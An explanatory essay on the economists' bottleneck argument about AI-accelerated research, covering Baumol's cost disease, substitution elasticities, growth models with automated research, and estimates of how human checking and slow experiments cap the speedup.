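# Economists' bottleneck argument and the checking of AI-generated research

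## Baumol's cost disease and the argument about checking

The bottleneck argument concerns how much artificial intelligence can speed up research. Economists who make the argument hold that even a huge improvement in one step of a research project brings a limited gain if the other steps improve slowly. AI systems can now write proofs, code and whole papers far faster than people can. But if people must still check the results, or if experiments remain slow, discovery speeds up much less than the writing of papers does. The argument descends from William Baumol's work in the 1960s on why concerts, schools and hospitals keep getting more expensive.

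### Two sectors and a horn quintet

Baumol (1967), in *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*, divided the economy into two kinds of activity. In manufacturing, labour is only a means to a product. People who buy an air conditioner don't mind how few hours of work went into it, so manufacturers can cut the hours year after year. In teaching or live music, the labour is more or less the product itself. A half-hour horn quintet takes its five players a combined two and a half hours of work, and audiences would not want them to play it faster.

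Both sectors hire from the same pool of workers, so their wages rise together. Suppose output per hour in the factories grows by 2 percent a year and wages everywhere keep pace. The factory's cost per unit stays flat, because each hour of work costs more but also produces more. The quintet's cost rises by 2 percent a year, because its players earn more for the same work. Baumol's cost disease is this tendency of slowly improving activities to take a growing share of spending, even when they are well managed.

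For the disease to slow the growth of the whole economy, one more condition must hold. If people respond to the higher price by going to fewer concerts, the slow sector shrinks and may disappear, as Baumol thought was happening to stately houses and handmade furniture. Growth suffers if society insists on keeping the two outputs in a constant ratio. Workers must then keep moving into the slow sector, and total output grows at the rate

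r / (1 + K·e^(rt))

where r is productivity growth in the fast sector, t is time, and K is the number of workers in the slow sector for each worker in the fast one at the start. With r at 2 percent and the workforce split evenly at first, growth begins at 1 percent a year. After about 110 years it has fallen to 0.2 percent, and nine workers in ten are in the slow sector.

### From sectors to research tasks

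Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, applied Baumol's idea to AI and to the production of both goods and ideas. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, treats a research project like an economy, with tasks in place of sectors. These tasks include defining a question, working out an approach, collecting and analysing data, and writing up. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives an example from economics: computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Economists call essential tasks that are slow to improve, like these, bottleneck tasks or weak links.

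Baumol's condition about the ratio also applies to research. Suppose a laboratory spends one hour generating each result and one hour checking it, and releases nothing unchecked. If generation comes to take no time, the whole staff ends up checking, and the laboratory produces twice as many results as before. It could produce more by checking less. Baumol saw the same option for the arts but disliked its consequences, which were the replacement of professionals by amateurs and a loss of quality. In research, the consequence is a literature of claims that nobody has examined. The bottleneck argument therefore rests on the assumptions that standards hold and that only checked results count as output.

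### How easily one task makes up for another

The laboratory in that example cannot replace a missing check with an extra result. Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily one input can replace another. Trammell and Korinek (2020), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, define it through a buyer with a fixed budget: if the price of one input falls by 1 percent relative to another, the buyer's relative purchases of it rise by σ percent. For left and right shoes σ is zero, because people want them in a one-to-one ratio whatever their prices. Factory goods and handmade goods replace each other easily, so when the Industrial Revolution made factory goods plentiful, people spent a larger share of their incomes on them. Food's share of spending, by contrast, fell as food became abundant.

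Inputs are gross complements when the elasticity of substitution between them, σ, is below one. The scarcest input then limits output, and an input that becomes more plentiful receives a smaller share of spending, which is the pattern Baumol described.

A CES function (for "constant elasticity of substitution") combines inputs into output with the same σ at every quantity. For two tasks of equal weight, generating results (G) and checking them (C), the formula is

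Y = (½·G^ρ + ½·C^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here Y is the output of checked results. The substitution parameter ρ is σ rewritten in the form the equations use, and it is negative when the inputs are gross complements. At σ = 1, ρ is zero and the formula would require dividing by zero, but its limit is √(GC).

These are all different kinds of averages, and Benjamin Jones uses a two-input example to show how much the kind matters. Suppose generation and checking both start at 1, so that output is 1 whatever the value of σ. Generation then becomes 1,000 times as productive, while checking does not change.

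| How the tasks combine | σ | ρ | Output with generation at 1,000 | Output with generation at 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect substitutes (arithmetic mean) | infinite | 1 | 500.5 | 500,000.5 |
| Geometric mean | 1 | 0 | 31.6 | 1,000 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.5 | −1 | 1.998 | 1.999998 |
| Perfect complements (the smaller of the two) | 0 | minus infinity | 1 | 1 |

The same thousandfold advance in generation multiplies output by about 500, 32 or 2, depending only on σ. In the harmonic case, generation enters the formula as 1/G, which approaches zero as G grows, so output can't rise above 2 unless checking also improves. A further thousandfold advance in generation would add only a tenth of 1 percent to output, while doubling the productivity of checking would raise output from about 2 to about 4. The cost disease therefore appears within a single project, because if each task earned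 what its last unit contributed, the first thousandfold advance would cut generation's share of the total from a half to a tenth of 1 percent.

The geometric mean has no ceiling, though output grows slowly. A ceiling appears only when σ is below one, and it rises steeply as σ approaches one. In this two-task example the ceiling is 2 for σ = 0.5, 16 for σ = 0.8 and 512 for σ = 0.9. We therefore learn rather little from knowing that two tasks are gross complements unless we also know how strongly they complement each other. These figures assume that the resources for checking are fixed. A laboratory that can move money from generation to checking does better. By Jones's formula, its ceiling at σ = 0.5 would be 4 instead of 2 if it began by spending equally on both.

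Engineers reach a similar conclusion by counting hours. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, holds that speeding up one part of a process saves at most the time that part used to take. In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, Blekhman supposes that reading the literature and forming hypotheses take 5 percent of a project's time. Making them 100 times as fast would shorten the project by slightly less than 5 percent.

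### Checking, experimentation and acceptance

Writers in this debate use "verification" for at least three activities, which can be slow for quite different reasons.

Checking means establishing whether a finished result is correct. It is slow when it requires expert attention and when the result is presented in a way that obscures the evidence for it. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) attributes part of the problem to the research paper itself, since a checker has to reconstruct from prose which evidence supports which claim. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026), which reports four attempts at autonomous research, warns that language models tend to mistake errors for signal and overrate mediocre results, so a checker has to go back to the raw data. In a survey by Codreanu and colleagues of scientists who save time by using AI, 46 percent spend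 more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output, according to *The Verification Bottleneck* (2026). Checking already takes up a real part of the time saved, but most of these scientists still keep much of it.

Experimentation means obtaining new evidence by running tests, in a laboratory or on computers. It may be slow for reasons unrelated to human attention. Cells grow at their own pace, patients in a trial have to be followed for years, and particle accelerators are scarce. Benjamin Jones therefore expects very capable AI to multiply progress in pure mathematics or software design, where the work is nearly all thinking, and to do much less for drug development or particle physics. AI research faces a similar constraint because large training experiments use a lot of computing power. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) finds that researchers and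 computing power in general substitute for each other easily, but that researchers and experiments near the scale of the largest models are complements. Whether experimentation is a bottleneck can therefore depend on which experiments one counts.

Acceptance is the decision of reviewers or users to rely on a result. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) argue that mathematicians come to believe a theorem by reading, criticising and generalising it, and that the supply of human attention for this is strictly limited. They criticise OpenAI's release in October 2026 of 722 AI-written manuscripts, with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. Their point about attention could hold even if the proofs are correct. A proof that a computer has checked line by line may be certain on the day it appears, yet it may be years before a reader understands why it works. Limited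 attention would therefore still limit acceptance if checking cost nothing.

Incentives also matter. *The Verification Bottleneck* models peer review as a kind of market, in which an editor decides how deeply to examine each paper and reviewers give their time according to the scientific contribution they expect from it. If easily produced AI-written papers lower that expectation, reviewers withdraw, which can make the loss worse. This can happen even if papers have not become harder to check.

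Peer review also does not guarantee that an accepted paper is free of errors, as the mathematician Tim Gehrunger notes in the Proofs and Prompts post *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026). Checking and experimentation can overlap, since a scientist who replicates someone else's experiment is doing both. Still, the distinction between them changes what a bottleneck would mean. A company that devises a better algorithm, tests it and puts it to use needs no referee, so slow experiments would delay it but slow journals hardly would.

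### The argument in premises

With these terms in hand, the argument is short.

1. Research tasks are gross complements.
2. Checking or experimentation is essential to research, and it stays in human hands or improves only slowly.
3. Its share of the work is not negligible.

Therefore the speedup of research as a whole has a ceiling, however fast AI makes the remaining tasks.

The conclusion follows from the premises by arithmetic, as the harmonic mean illustrates, so any dispute has to be about the premises. The argument depends mostly on the second premise. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) states it in its strong form, that AI agents increase output while the capacity for verification stays constant. It adds that AI cannot relieve the shortage, because someone would then have to verify the AI's verifications. In *AI in Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl treat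 human judgment as indispensable for some tasks, such as weighing trade-offs and finding explanations where data are sparse. Their model assumes this, so it is not evidence that humans will always be needed for those tasks.

Other writers make a weaker claim that is easily confused with this one. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* claims that reliable verification remains expensive compared with generation. That may well be true, but it does little to support the argument. Suppose generation becomes 1,000 times as productive and checking 100 times. Checking is then ten times as expensive relative to generation as it used to be, but output in the harmonic case has still risen about 182-fold. The speedup stays small only if checking improves slowly in absolute terms, not just more slowly than generation. *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (2026)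 illustrates the difference. It predicts that the bottleneck of science will shift entirely from generating ideas to verifying them, but in the same passage it reports that AI models, under a strict routine of self-correction, already find subtle flaws in advanced proofs.

The conclusion is also more modest than it may sound. Research could still speed up, and the ceiling on the speedup may be very high. If checking took one hour in every hundred of a project and AI reduced the other ninety-nine to nothing, research would run a hundred times as fast.

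The ceiling can also rise. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models AI research with tasks that are gross complements, as the first premise requires, but lets the share of tasks that only humans can do shrink as the technology improves. The human tasks limit the pace at any moment, but that limit rises as AI takes over more of them. In the simple count of hours, the ceiling doubles each time the human share halves.

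## What growth models say about automated research

How fast knowledge grows over decades depends on more than the maximum speed of a single research project. Discoveries accumulate and can make later ones easier or harder to find, and a richer economy can build more machines for research. Growth models include these effects. A good starting point is the model by Aghion and colleagues, which circulated in 2017 and appeared as a book chapter in 2019.

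### An equation for new ideas

An idea production function gives the rate of new discoveries from researchers, machines and existing knowledge. In this model it is

new ideas per year = A^φ · (∫₀¹ X_i^ρ di)^(1/ρ), with ρ below zero

A is the stock of knowledge, which also determines how much each worker in the rest of the economy produces. The second factor is a CES function over a continuum of research tasks, where X_i is the amount of work done on task i. People do each task until someone automates it, after which a unit of machinery can replace a researcher.

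The exponent φ, or research feedback, describes how existing knowledge affects the discovery of new ideas. If φ is zero, a fixed research staff finds the same number of ideas every year, however much people already know. If φ is positive, existing knowledge helps researchers find more. If φ is negative, each discovery makes the next one harder. Steady percentage growth requires more new ideas every year, because the same number is a smaller percentage of a larger stock. With a fixed staff and no further automation, growth therefore slows towards zero unless φ is at least one.

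Aghion and colleagues model bottlenecks in research mathematically, but they do not discuss the checking of AI output, so the claim that checking is the bottleneck needs another source. They list "carrying out experiments" among the tasks that automation has already helped with, along with sequencing genomes and solving mathematical problems.

### One wave of automation, or a steady stream

Suppose machines take over half of the research tasks and then no more. As the economy grows, machines become plentiful and researchers do not. With ρ below zero, the scarce researchers end up setting the pace, and the equation approaches

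new ideas per year ∝ A^φ · C · S, with C = (1 − β)^((1−ρ)/ρ)

where S is the number of researchers and β is the share of tasks that machines do. At ρ = −1, C equals 1/(1 − β)², so halving the tasks left to people makes the same staff four times as effective. One doubling comes from putting twice as many people on each remaining task. The other comes from the automated tasks, which no longer hold back the total.

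Discovery runs four times as fast at first. But when φ is below one, the additional knowledge gradually pulls percentage growth back to its old rate. At φ = 0.5, knowledge ends up 16 times as high as it would otherwise have been. If the number of researchers rises by 1 percent a year, long-run growth is 2 percent a year both before and after the wave. Economists call this a level effect, as opposed to a growth effect, which changes the long-run rate. A level effect of 16 would be enormous for anyone living through it, even with long-run growth unchanged.

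The result changes if automation continues. Aghion and colleagues let machines take over a constant fraction θ of the remaining tasks each year, so that people's share of the tasks shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. Long-run growth is then

growth of A = (growth of C + growth of S) / (1 − φ), where C grows at the rate θ(1 − ρ)/(−ρ)

If θ = 1 percent, ρ = −1, φ = 0.5 and the number of researchers is fixed, C grows at 2 percent a year. Dividing by 0.5 gives knowledge growth of 4 percent a year. Without automation, growth would fade to zero. Steady automation sustains growth by repeating a level effect. At 1 percent a year, people's share of the tasks halves about every 69 years, and 4 percent growth multiplies knowledge by 16 over the same period.

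People remain essential and scarce throughout this example, but growth continues because they concentrate on an ever narrower set of tasks. If the set stopped narrowing, say at the checking of results, growth would fade again. So the bottleneck argument holds only if the set of human tasks stops shrinking, and it isn't enough that some of those tasks remain.

The model can't be used to predict whether it will, because θ is an assumption. Philip Trammell, who reviewed Aghion and colleagues for The Unjournal, which publishes open evaluations of research, pointed out that the automation of research is presumably itself a product of research, and asked when the process can sustain itself. The three economists agree that this question is crucial for further work. Among later models, *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) stresses how weak links restrain the acceleration, while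 *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) finds that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if tasks are automated fast enough.

### When machines are the scarce input

The 4 percent result depends on researchers setting the pace, which they do only if machines multiply faster than effective research labour (the number of researchers times C). In the example, the number of machines grows with the economy at 4 percent and effective labour grows at 2 percent, so the condition holds. With a fixed population, it holds whenever φ is positive.

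Trammell and Korinek, in the 2023 version of their review, work out what happens otherwise. When ρ is negative, growth follows whichever input grows more slowly, which can be the machines. Suppose φ is −2, the number of researchers and the population both grow by 1 percent a year, and C grows by 2 percent as before. Research labour alone would allow growth of (2 + 1)/3, or 1 percent a year. But knowledge now accumulates so slowly that the economy can't build machines fast enough, and growth settles at 0.5 percent. Automating tasks faster would not raise that rate. With a fixed population, long-run growth would be zero.

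So the human step need not be the slow one even when tasks are strong complements. Trammell and Korinek take the value of −2 from the most extensive study of whether ideas are getting harder to find, by Bloom and three co-authors (2020).

### Easier substitution and full automation

All of this assumes that σ is below one. At σ = 1, a single wave of automation raises long-run growth, because machines can accumulate without limit and their weight in research permanently increases. With φ = 0.5, the 2023 formulas imply explosive growth once machines do more than half of the research tasks.

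Aghion and colleagues give a similar example in which machines take over tasks in the production of goods as well as ideas. If machines do half of the tasks in each, and φ is again 0.5, growth explodes provided that a 1 percent rise in knowledge adds more than half a percent to output. Trammell found an error in the proof, which Aghion and colleagues corrected. He also thought they had understated the result, since it implies that fully automating both goods production and research would produce an explosion whatever the value of φ.

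When σ is above one, output depends mainly on the plentiful input, and research can run on machines alone. Under fairly general conditions, ordinary investment is then enough to make growth explode without further automation.

Full automation of research has a similar result even if the tasks are complements. Once machines do everything, the number of researchers drops out of the equation, and new ideas per year equal K·A^φ, where K is the stock of machines. More knowledge makes the economy richer, a richer economy builds more machines, and more machines produce more knowledge. If φ is positive, growth accelerates so fast that income in the equations becomes infinite at a finite date, which Aghion and colleagues call a singularity. They also describe a milder explosion, in which the growth rate rises without limit but stays finite at every date. In a simplified version with knowledge, A,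 in place of K, growth that starts at 4 percent a year with φ = 0.5 reaches 8 percent after 25 years, and knowledge becomes infinite after 50.

The table applies these formulas to three values of φ, with ρ = −1 and a fixed population and research staff.

| Research feedback (φ) | People's share of research tasks halves once | People's share shrinks by 1 percent every year | Machines do every research task |
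|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | Knowledge ends up 1.6 times as high; growth fades to zero | Growth fades to zero | Growth fades to zero |
| 0.5 | Knowledge ends up 16 times as high; growth fades to zero | Growth of 4 percent a year | Singularity |
| 1 | Growth becomes four times as fast, permanently | Growth keeps accelerating | Singularity |

Going down a column matters at least as much as going across a row. Someone who thinks φ is −2 can doubt that automated research leads to explosive growth without assuming any human bottleneck, while someone who thinks φ is 0.5 would have to put a lot of weight on the last few human tasks to doubt it.

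### Objections to a singularity

Aghion and colleagues themselves offer several reasons why the singularity might not arrive. The most obvious is that AI may never master some essential task. Growth could still be faster than today, but the continued need for people in the process would limit it.

Another constraint is the difficulty of finding new ideas. If φ is negative, growth slows even under full automation. The authors distinguish two causes, which AI would affect differently. One is that human researchers must spend ever longer learning what others already know, a burden that a machine might escape if it can absorb far more of the literature. The other is that good ideas may be running out, in which case AI would face the same shortage.

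Their last technical objection applies even to a superintelligence that can do every task. Laws of nature may limit some essential activities, which would then become the bottleneck. Computers have become about 10^11 times as fast since the Second World War, while power plants have improved modestly and face a thermodynamic limit. They add that this increase in computing power has not made the economy grow faster.

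That history is good evidence that arithmetic was never the scarce input. It is weaker evidence about a technology that could also do the tasks that used to accompany the arithmetic. Natural laws also seem more likely to create a bottleneck in experimentation than in checking, because no natural law sets a minimum time for finding a mistake in a proof.

### Machines first, people second

An appendix to the paper comes closest to describing machines that generate research and people who check it. In the appendix, innovation takes two steps. The first produces a new general technology, and AI can make this step arbitrarily fast. In the second, human researchers develop a product that uses the technology. This second step is development rather than checking, but it comes after the AI step, as checking would.

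Suppose each step takes four years on average. If AI makes the first step instantaneous, an innovation arrives every four years instead of every eight, which is the limited speedup the bottleneck argument predicts. The appendix also models incentives. Whoever completes the human step earns monopoly profits until the next innovation displaces the product. Faster innovation shortens that period, so fewer people find research worth doing. If half the researchers left, the human step would take eight years, and innovations would arrive no faster than before AI.

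Aghion and colleagues conclude that as the first step, done by machines, becomes instantaneous, human research falls to zero and growth stops. Their equations seem to support a weaker claim, that a faster machine step discourages human research but doesn't end it. When the first step takes no time, the equations reduce to those of the ordinary one-step model at the start of the appendix. People continue doing research in that model because their own step still takes time, which protects the latest innovator. They also note that the halt wouldn't occur if AI could perform the second step.

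### The "natural case"

Aghion and colleagues concentrate on σ below one, where tasks are complementary, and call this "the natural case to consider". They do so partly because the alternative gives explosive growth too easily. If machines could simply replace researchers, investment alone should already have made growth explode, and it hasn't.

Trammell and Korinek quote this passage in 2023 as an example of a wider habit. (Their quotation has "gross substitutes" where the original has complements.) They think economists pay little attention to explosive growth because the norm is to study only models in which long-run growth is roughly constant, as it has been in industrial countries for a century or two. But growth rose with the Industrial Revolution, and a technology of similar importance could raise it again.

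Both sides are partly right, and they are partly talking about different things. The historical record suggests that machines have so far complemented researchers. But σ in the model describes how tasks combine, and AI can change who does the tasks without changing σ. In Trammell and Korinek's 2025 revision, published in the *Annual Review of Economics* in 2026, automating every task makes machines and people perfect substitutes even though the tasks are still complements. One can therefore accept the bottleneck argument's first premise on past evidence and still doubt its second.

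### What automating research alone would do

The revision draws a more cautious conclusion about research than the singularity examples might suggest. It adds a parameter, λ, for the returns to adding researchers, so doubling the research staff multiplies the rate of discovery by 2^λ. A λ below one means researchers partly duplicate each other's work. The ratio λ/(1 − φ) is the long-run percentage gain in technology from a 1 percent increase in research effort. If AI automates research but not the production of goods, growth explodes only when this ratio is above one.

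Bloom and co-authors put it at about 1/3. At that value, automating research alone would not sustain even steady exponential growth with a constant population. With a growing population, it would raise long-run growth from one third to one half of the population growth rate. This pessimistic result assumes that research is fully automated, so it does not depend on slow checking or any other task that AI can't do. It arises because ideas get harder to find faster than the growing stock of machines can compensate.

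Progress could still be very fast in the first years. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips that existed in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers, and this capacity has been doubling about every ten months. Such a surge might also bring forward the automation of everything else, which would make the acceleration last.

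The estimate of 1/3 may also be too low for AI. It comes from a period when the research workforce grew by taking in less able people. Ekerdt and Wu adjust for this and get 3/5. A laboratory can avoid the problem by running many copies of its best model. The ratio is about 5 in semiconductors and appears to be above one in AI software, the fields that matter most for AI that improves itself. Both figures are probably too high, because they leave out spillovers from other industries and other inputs.

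Trammell and Korinek also describe a bottleneck in practical knowledge, which has little to do with reasoning or checking. Much of this knowledge comes from doing things in the world, while AI systems have advanced largely by drawing on data that people have put on the internet. If further progress requires new information from factories, clinics and offices, even a large population of virtual Einsteins would eventually have to wait for the economy to generate it. This is close to the experimentation bottleneck, except that the information comes from activity across the whole economy.

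### Experiments that have to wait for each other

Most of these models assume that enough researchers can make discovery go as fast as one likes, even though each additional researcher may contribute less. The 2025 revision considers the possibility that the growth rate instead approaches a fixed maximum however many researchers join, "due to the need for serial experiments". When the design of one experiment depends on the result of the last, a thousand laboratories can't finish the series a thousand times sooner. Automating research would then move growth closer to the maximum but not past it. The data are little help here, because a ratio such as λ/(1 − φ) can have the same value whether λ and 1 − φ are both large or both tiny.

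Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, develops this into a model. He imagines engineers trying to double the productivity of a robot factory. With today's tools, no number of engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, several times over. Better tools, such as a simulator accurate enough to try many changes at once, can raise the maximum speed of improvement. That maximum is fixed at any moment, but it can rise over time, and the outcome depends on how fast it rises.

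If the ability to work in parallel improves at least as fast as the supply of research effort, the usual results still hold. If it improves more slowly, but faster than the technology under study, growth still explodes, but later. If it improves just fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate forever. Trammell says hardly anyone has studied which case applies. He suggests giving ever larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how much they achieve in a fixed time.

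The philosopher Toby Ord observes that AI improves in rounds, with each system helping to build the next, whereas the usual equations treat improvement as continuous. A singularity, meaning infinite growth by a finite date, would require infinitely many rounds before that date, so the time for each round would have to shrink towards zero. That would be impossible if each round included a training run, an experiment or a human check with some minimum duration. Growth could still keep accelerating, because each round could bring a larger improvement than the one before.

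## How large a speedup the remaining steps allow

Growth models follow knowledge over decades, but Benjamin Jones calculates how much faster a laboratory or research field with a fixed budget would make progress if AI improved now. His answer depends on the share of research tasks that machines can do, how productive the machines are at those tasks, and how strongly the tasks depend on one another, which σ measures.

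### The ceiling for a fixed budget

The calculation is easiest to follow through costs. If a laboratory divides its budget among tasks as well as it can, a unit of research costs

(a₁·c₁^(1−σ) + a₂·c₂^(1−σ) + …)^(1/(1−σ))

where c₁ is the cost of doing one unit of the first task, a₁ is the weight of that task, and so on. Each term's share of the sum inside the brackets equals that task's share of spending. Now suppose AI becomes so productive that its tasks cost nothing. When σ is below one, their terms drop to zero. The sum shrinks to s, the remaining share, meaning the share of spending that used to go to the tasks AI has not taken over or sped up. The same budget then buys more research by a factor of

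maximum speedup = s^(−1/(1−σ))

Salaries make up about two thirds of research spending in the United States and other rich countries. If machines became infinitely productive at everything they already do, s would be two thirds, and at σ = 0.5 research would go 2.25 times as fast. Machines 100 times as productive as today's would achieve most of that gain, making research 2.04 times as fast. Even 2.25 may be too high, because much of the other third pays for buildings, materials and instruments that AI might not improve. If AI improved only half of that third, research would go at most 1.44 times as fast.

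The ceiling rises much faster when AI takes over tasks from people. If it also took over 25 percent of the human tasks, the ceiling would be fourfold. At 90 percent, s would fall to one fifteenth and the ceiling would be 225-fold. Jones uses a tenfold speedup as his threshold for "transformative" AI, because growth rates rose by a factor of ten to twenty with the Industrial Revolution. In his example, people start with half of all research tasks, and AI can't reach the threshold, however intelligent it is, until it has taken over about half of those tasks. To reach it at 60 percent, machines would have to become about 100 times as productive as they are now, and at 80 percent about ten times.

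American economic history fits this pattern. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950 while machines kept improving at their historical rate, productivity growth in the private business sector up to 2023 would have been 87 percent lower.

### A worked illustration for checking

Suppose checking takes 10 percent of research spending, a figure chosen for easy arithmetic, and AI doesn't improve checking but becomes infinitely productive at everything else. The table gives the resulting limits on the speedup, along with the speedup from a large but finite improvement.

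| σ | Ceiling if researchers can move into checking | Ceiling if they cannot | Speedup if the other tasks become 1,000 times as productive and researchers can move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 10 | 1 | 9.9 |
| 0.2 | 18 | 1.8 | 17 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 10 | 61 |
| 0.8 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 271 |

When everything else is free, the laboratory can spend its whole budget on checking, ten times as much as before. When σ is near zero, each result needs a fixed amount of checking, so this increase accounts for the entire tenfold gain. At higher values of σ, abundant work on the other tasks replaces some of the checking. For example, AI might pick out the results most worth checking or present the evidence so that a checker can review it faster.

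Researchers may not be able to move into checking. Someone who has spent a career running chemical reactions can't easily referee a proof, and training new specialists takes years. If the amount of checking stays fixed, the ceiling on the speedup is s^(−σ/(1−σ)). When the remaining share s is 10 percent and σ = 0.5, that ceiling is 10, compared with 100 if researchers can move. At the same share, letting researchers move raises the ceiling tenfold for every value of σ.

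The ceiling is more than 5,000 times as high at σ = 0.8 as at σ = 0.2. At 0.8 it hardly matters in practice, because even a thousandfold improvement leaves the speedup far below it. Doubling the productivity of checking would double every ceiling in the table.

### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, the engineers' version of the argument, also has an exact form. If a fraction s of a program's running time cannot be shortened and the rest becomes k times as fast, the whole program speeds up by

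1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

which can never exceed 1/s, or tenfold when s is a tenth.

Jones cites Amdahl's law as a case of σ = 0.5, because the speed of the whole program is a weighted harmonic mean of the speeds of its parts. But his own ceiling at σ = 0.5 is 1/s², or 100-fold in the example. The ceilings differ because Amdahl's law already accounts for the processor moving to the next step as soon as it finishes one, while Jones starts from the harmonic mean and also lets the laboratory shift its budget. The law's 10-fold limit matches the table's entries for σ near zero with researchers who can move and for σ = 0.5 with researchers who cannot. If research works like a computer program, the ceiling in this example is therefore 10-fold.

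### Evidence that research tasks are complements

The first premise of the bottleneck argument is that σ is below one in research. Jones's main statistical evidence for this comes from scientific teams. *Decoding team and individual impact in science and invention* (Ahmadpoor and Jones, 2019) measured the citation impact of individual scientists and inventors and examined how well it predicted the impact of their joint work. A team's impact was typically near the harmonic average of its members' scores, which corresponds to σ = 0.5 and means that the less cited members mattered more than the stars. When hundreds of fields were analysed separately, σ was below one in all of them, with a median of about 0.5.

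These estimates are based on differences among people, but the bottleneck argument is about what happens when machines improve at some tasks. Jones acknowledges this but thinks the same principles apply. There are two reasons to be less confident. A famous scientist who writes a paper with a little-known colleague may have chosen a minor project, in which case the colleague did not hold the paper back. And even if a weak teammate does hold a team back, that doesn't show how far better generation of results can make up for scarce checking. Jones suggests testing this more directly by experimentally varying the inputs to individual tasks and measuring the effect on the finished research.

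In a talk for the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, *AI in Research & Development*, Benjamin Jones (2026) also pointed out that 98 percent is an excellent exam mark, but a rocket with 2 percent of its parts missing won't fly. If failure at one task ruins the whole project, good work on other tasks cannot fully replace it. But this is also true at σ = 1, where an input of zero makes output zero even though there is no ceiling. The argument therefore rules out easy substitution, but it doesn't show that σ is as low as 0.5.

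### What computers did to research

Computers provide the longest historical test. Benjamin Jones says that the matrix calculation behind one large regression would take him a lifetime by hand, and his computer finishes it in a minute. Regression is central to economics, but economists' understanding of the economy has not advanced at anything like that rate. Similarly, he says, dark matter remains unexplained despite telescopes, and many diseases remain uncured despite microscopes. In the talk he conceded that progress in understanding is hard to measure, so this is an informed impression more than a measurement.

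Charles Jones, like Aghion and colleagues, makes the comparison for the whole economy. He says that a desktop computer today has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but people are nowhere near 100 million times as productive.

The contrast is weaker evidence for a low σ than it seems, because computers account for a small part of spending. Even at σ = 1, an input that receives 3 percent of spending raises output only about 1.7-fold when it becomes 100 million times as plentiful. The change in that share over time is more informative, because at σ = 1 the share would stay constant however cheap computing became. Jones and Tonetti report that the share of American business income paid to computers and other information technology fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent, as one would expect if σ is below 1. They set σ at 0.3 in their main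 calculations, drawing on estimates of how easily capital replaces labour. Their evidence covers the production of goods and services, so it supports the first premise for research only by analogy.

Benjamin Jones cites the economist Bronwyn Hall's discussion of particle physics, where computers transformed important tasks but people still do a large share of the essential work. New instruments can create new tasks for people. If AI does the same, the share of work left to people could fall more slowly than the list of tasks AI has mastered would suggest.

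### Researchers and computing power in AI companies

Economists have estimated σ directly for AI research, where experiments run on computers. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu use 27 annual observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that decade, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies responded by using far more computing power per researcher, it must be easy to substitute one for the other.

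Their first specification treats raw computing power as the input and gives σ = 2.58. By that estimate, plentiful AI researchers could make up for scarce computing power, and research would have no upper limit.

The second specification counts how many experiments a company could run at close to the scale of its largest models. Those models grew so quickly that each experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though computing became cheaper. Companies still devoted a growing share of their spending to computing, which suggests that researchers could not do without the experiments. The estimate of σ is −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is about zero, adding a million AI researchers without more large experiments would achieve almost nothing.

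The data are too weak to show which of the two estimates is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for the computing power that each company used for research. They took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. This assumes that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. With the ratio fixed, that estimate depends only on how staff numbers moved with prices for a given amount of training. The staff numbers include people who do no research, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. The first estimate is also fragile, because a different calculation of computing prices lowers it from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the line between substitutes and complements.

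### Better experiments instead of more experiments

Even if experiments are essential, researchers may be able to learn more from each one by choosing them more carefully. Whitfill and Wu describe another approach, which is to run smaller experiments. If researchers could predict a full-size model's behaviour from an experiment a thousandth of the size, the same computers could run a thousand times as many useful experiments.

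*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured the second skill on eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as selecting training data for a language model. The AI model being tested proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, the same in every run, carried out the experiments. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. Twenty-four human experts worked with the same coding agent and limits. At least two experts attempted each problem, and the best human attempt at each became the standard.

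Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 used computing 2.3 times as efficiently as that standard, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Using less computing saves time as well as money, because the experiments run one after another on the same chip. In Jones's model, an AI that makes experiments 2.3 times as productive raises the ceiling on research by the same factor, whatever the value of σ.

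Predicting a result without running the experiment would save even more. Jaffe and Sherburn gave models the descriptions of 1,173 experiments, along with earlier scores from the same projects, and asked them to predict the next score. The best models have closed half of the gap between the accuracy of repeating the last score and the estimated limit that random variation places on accuracy. If the trend continues, models will close 90 percent of that gap by October 2030.

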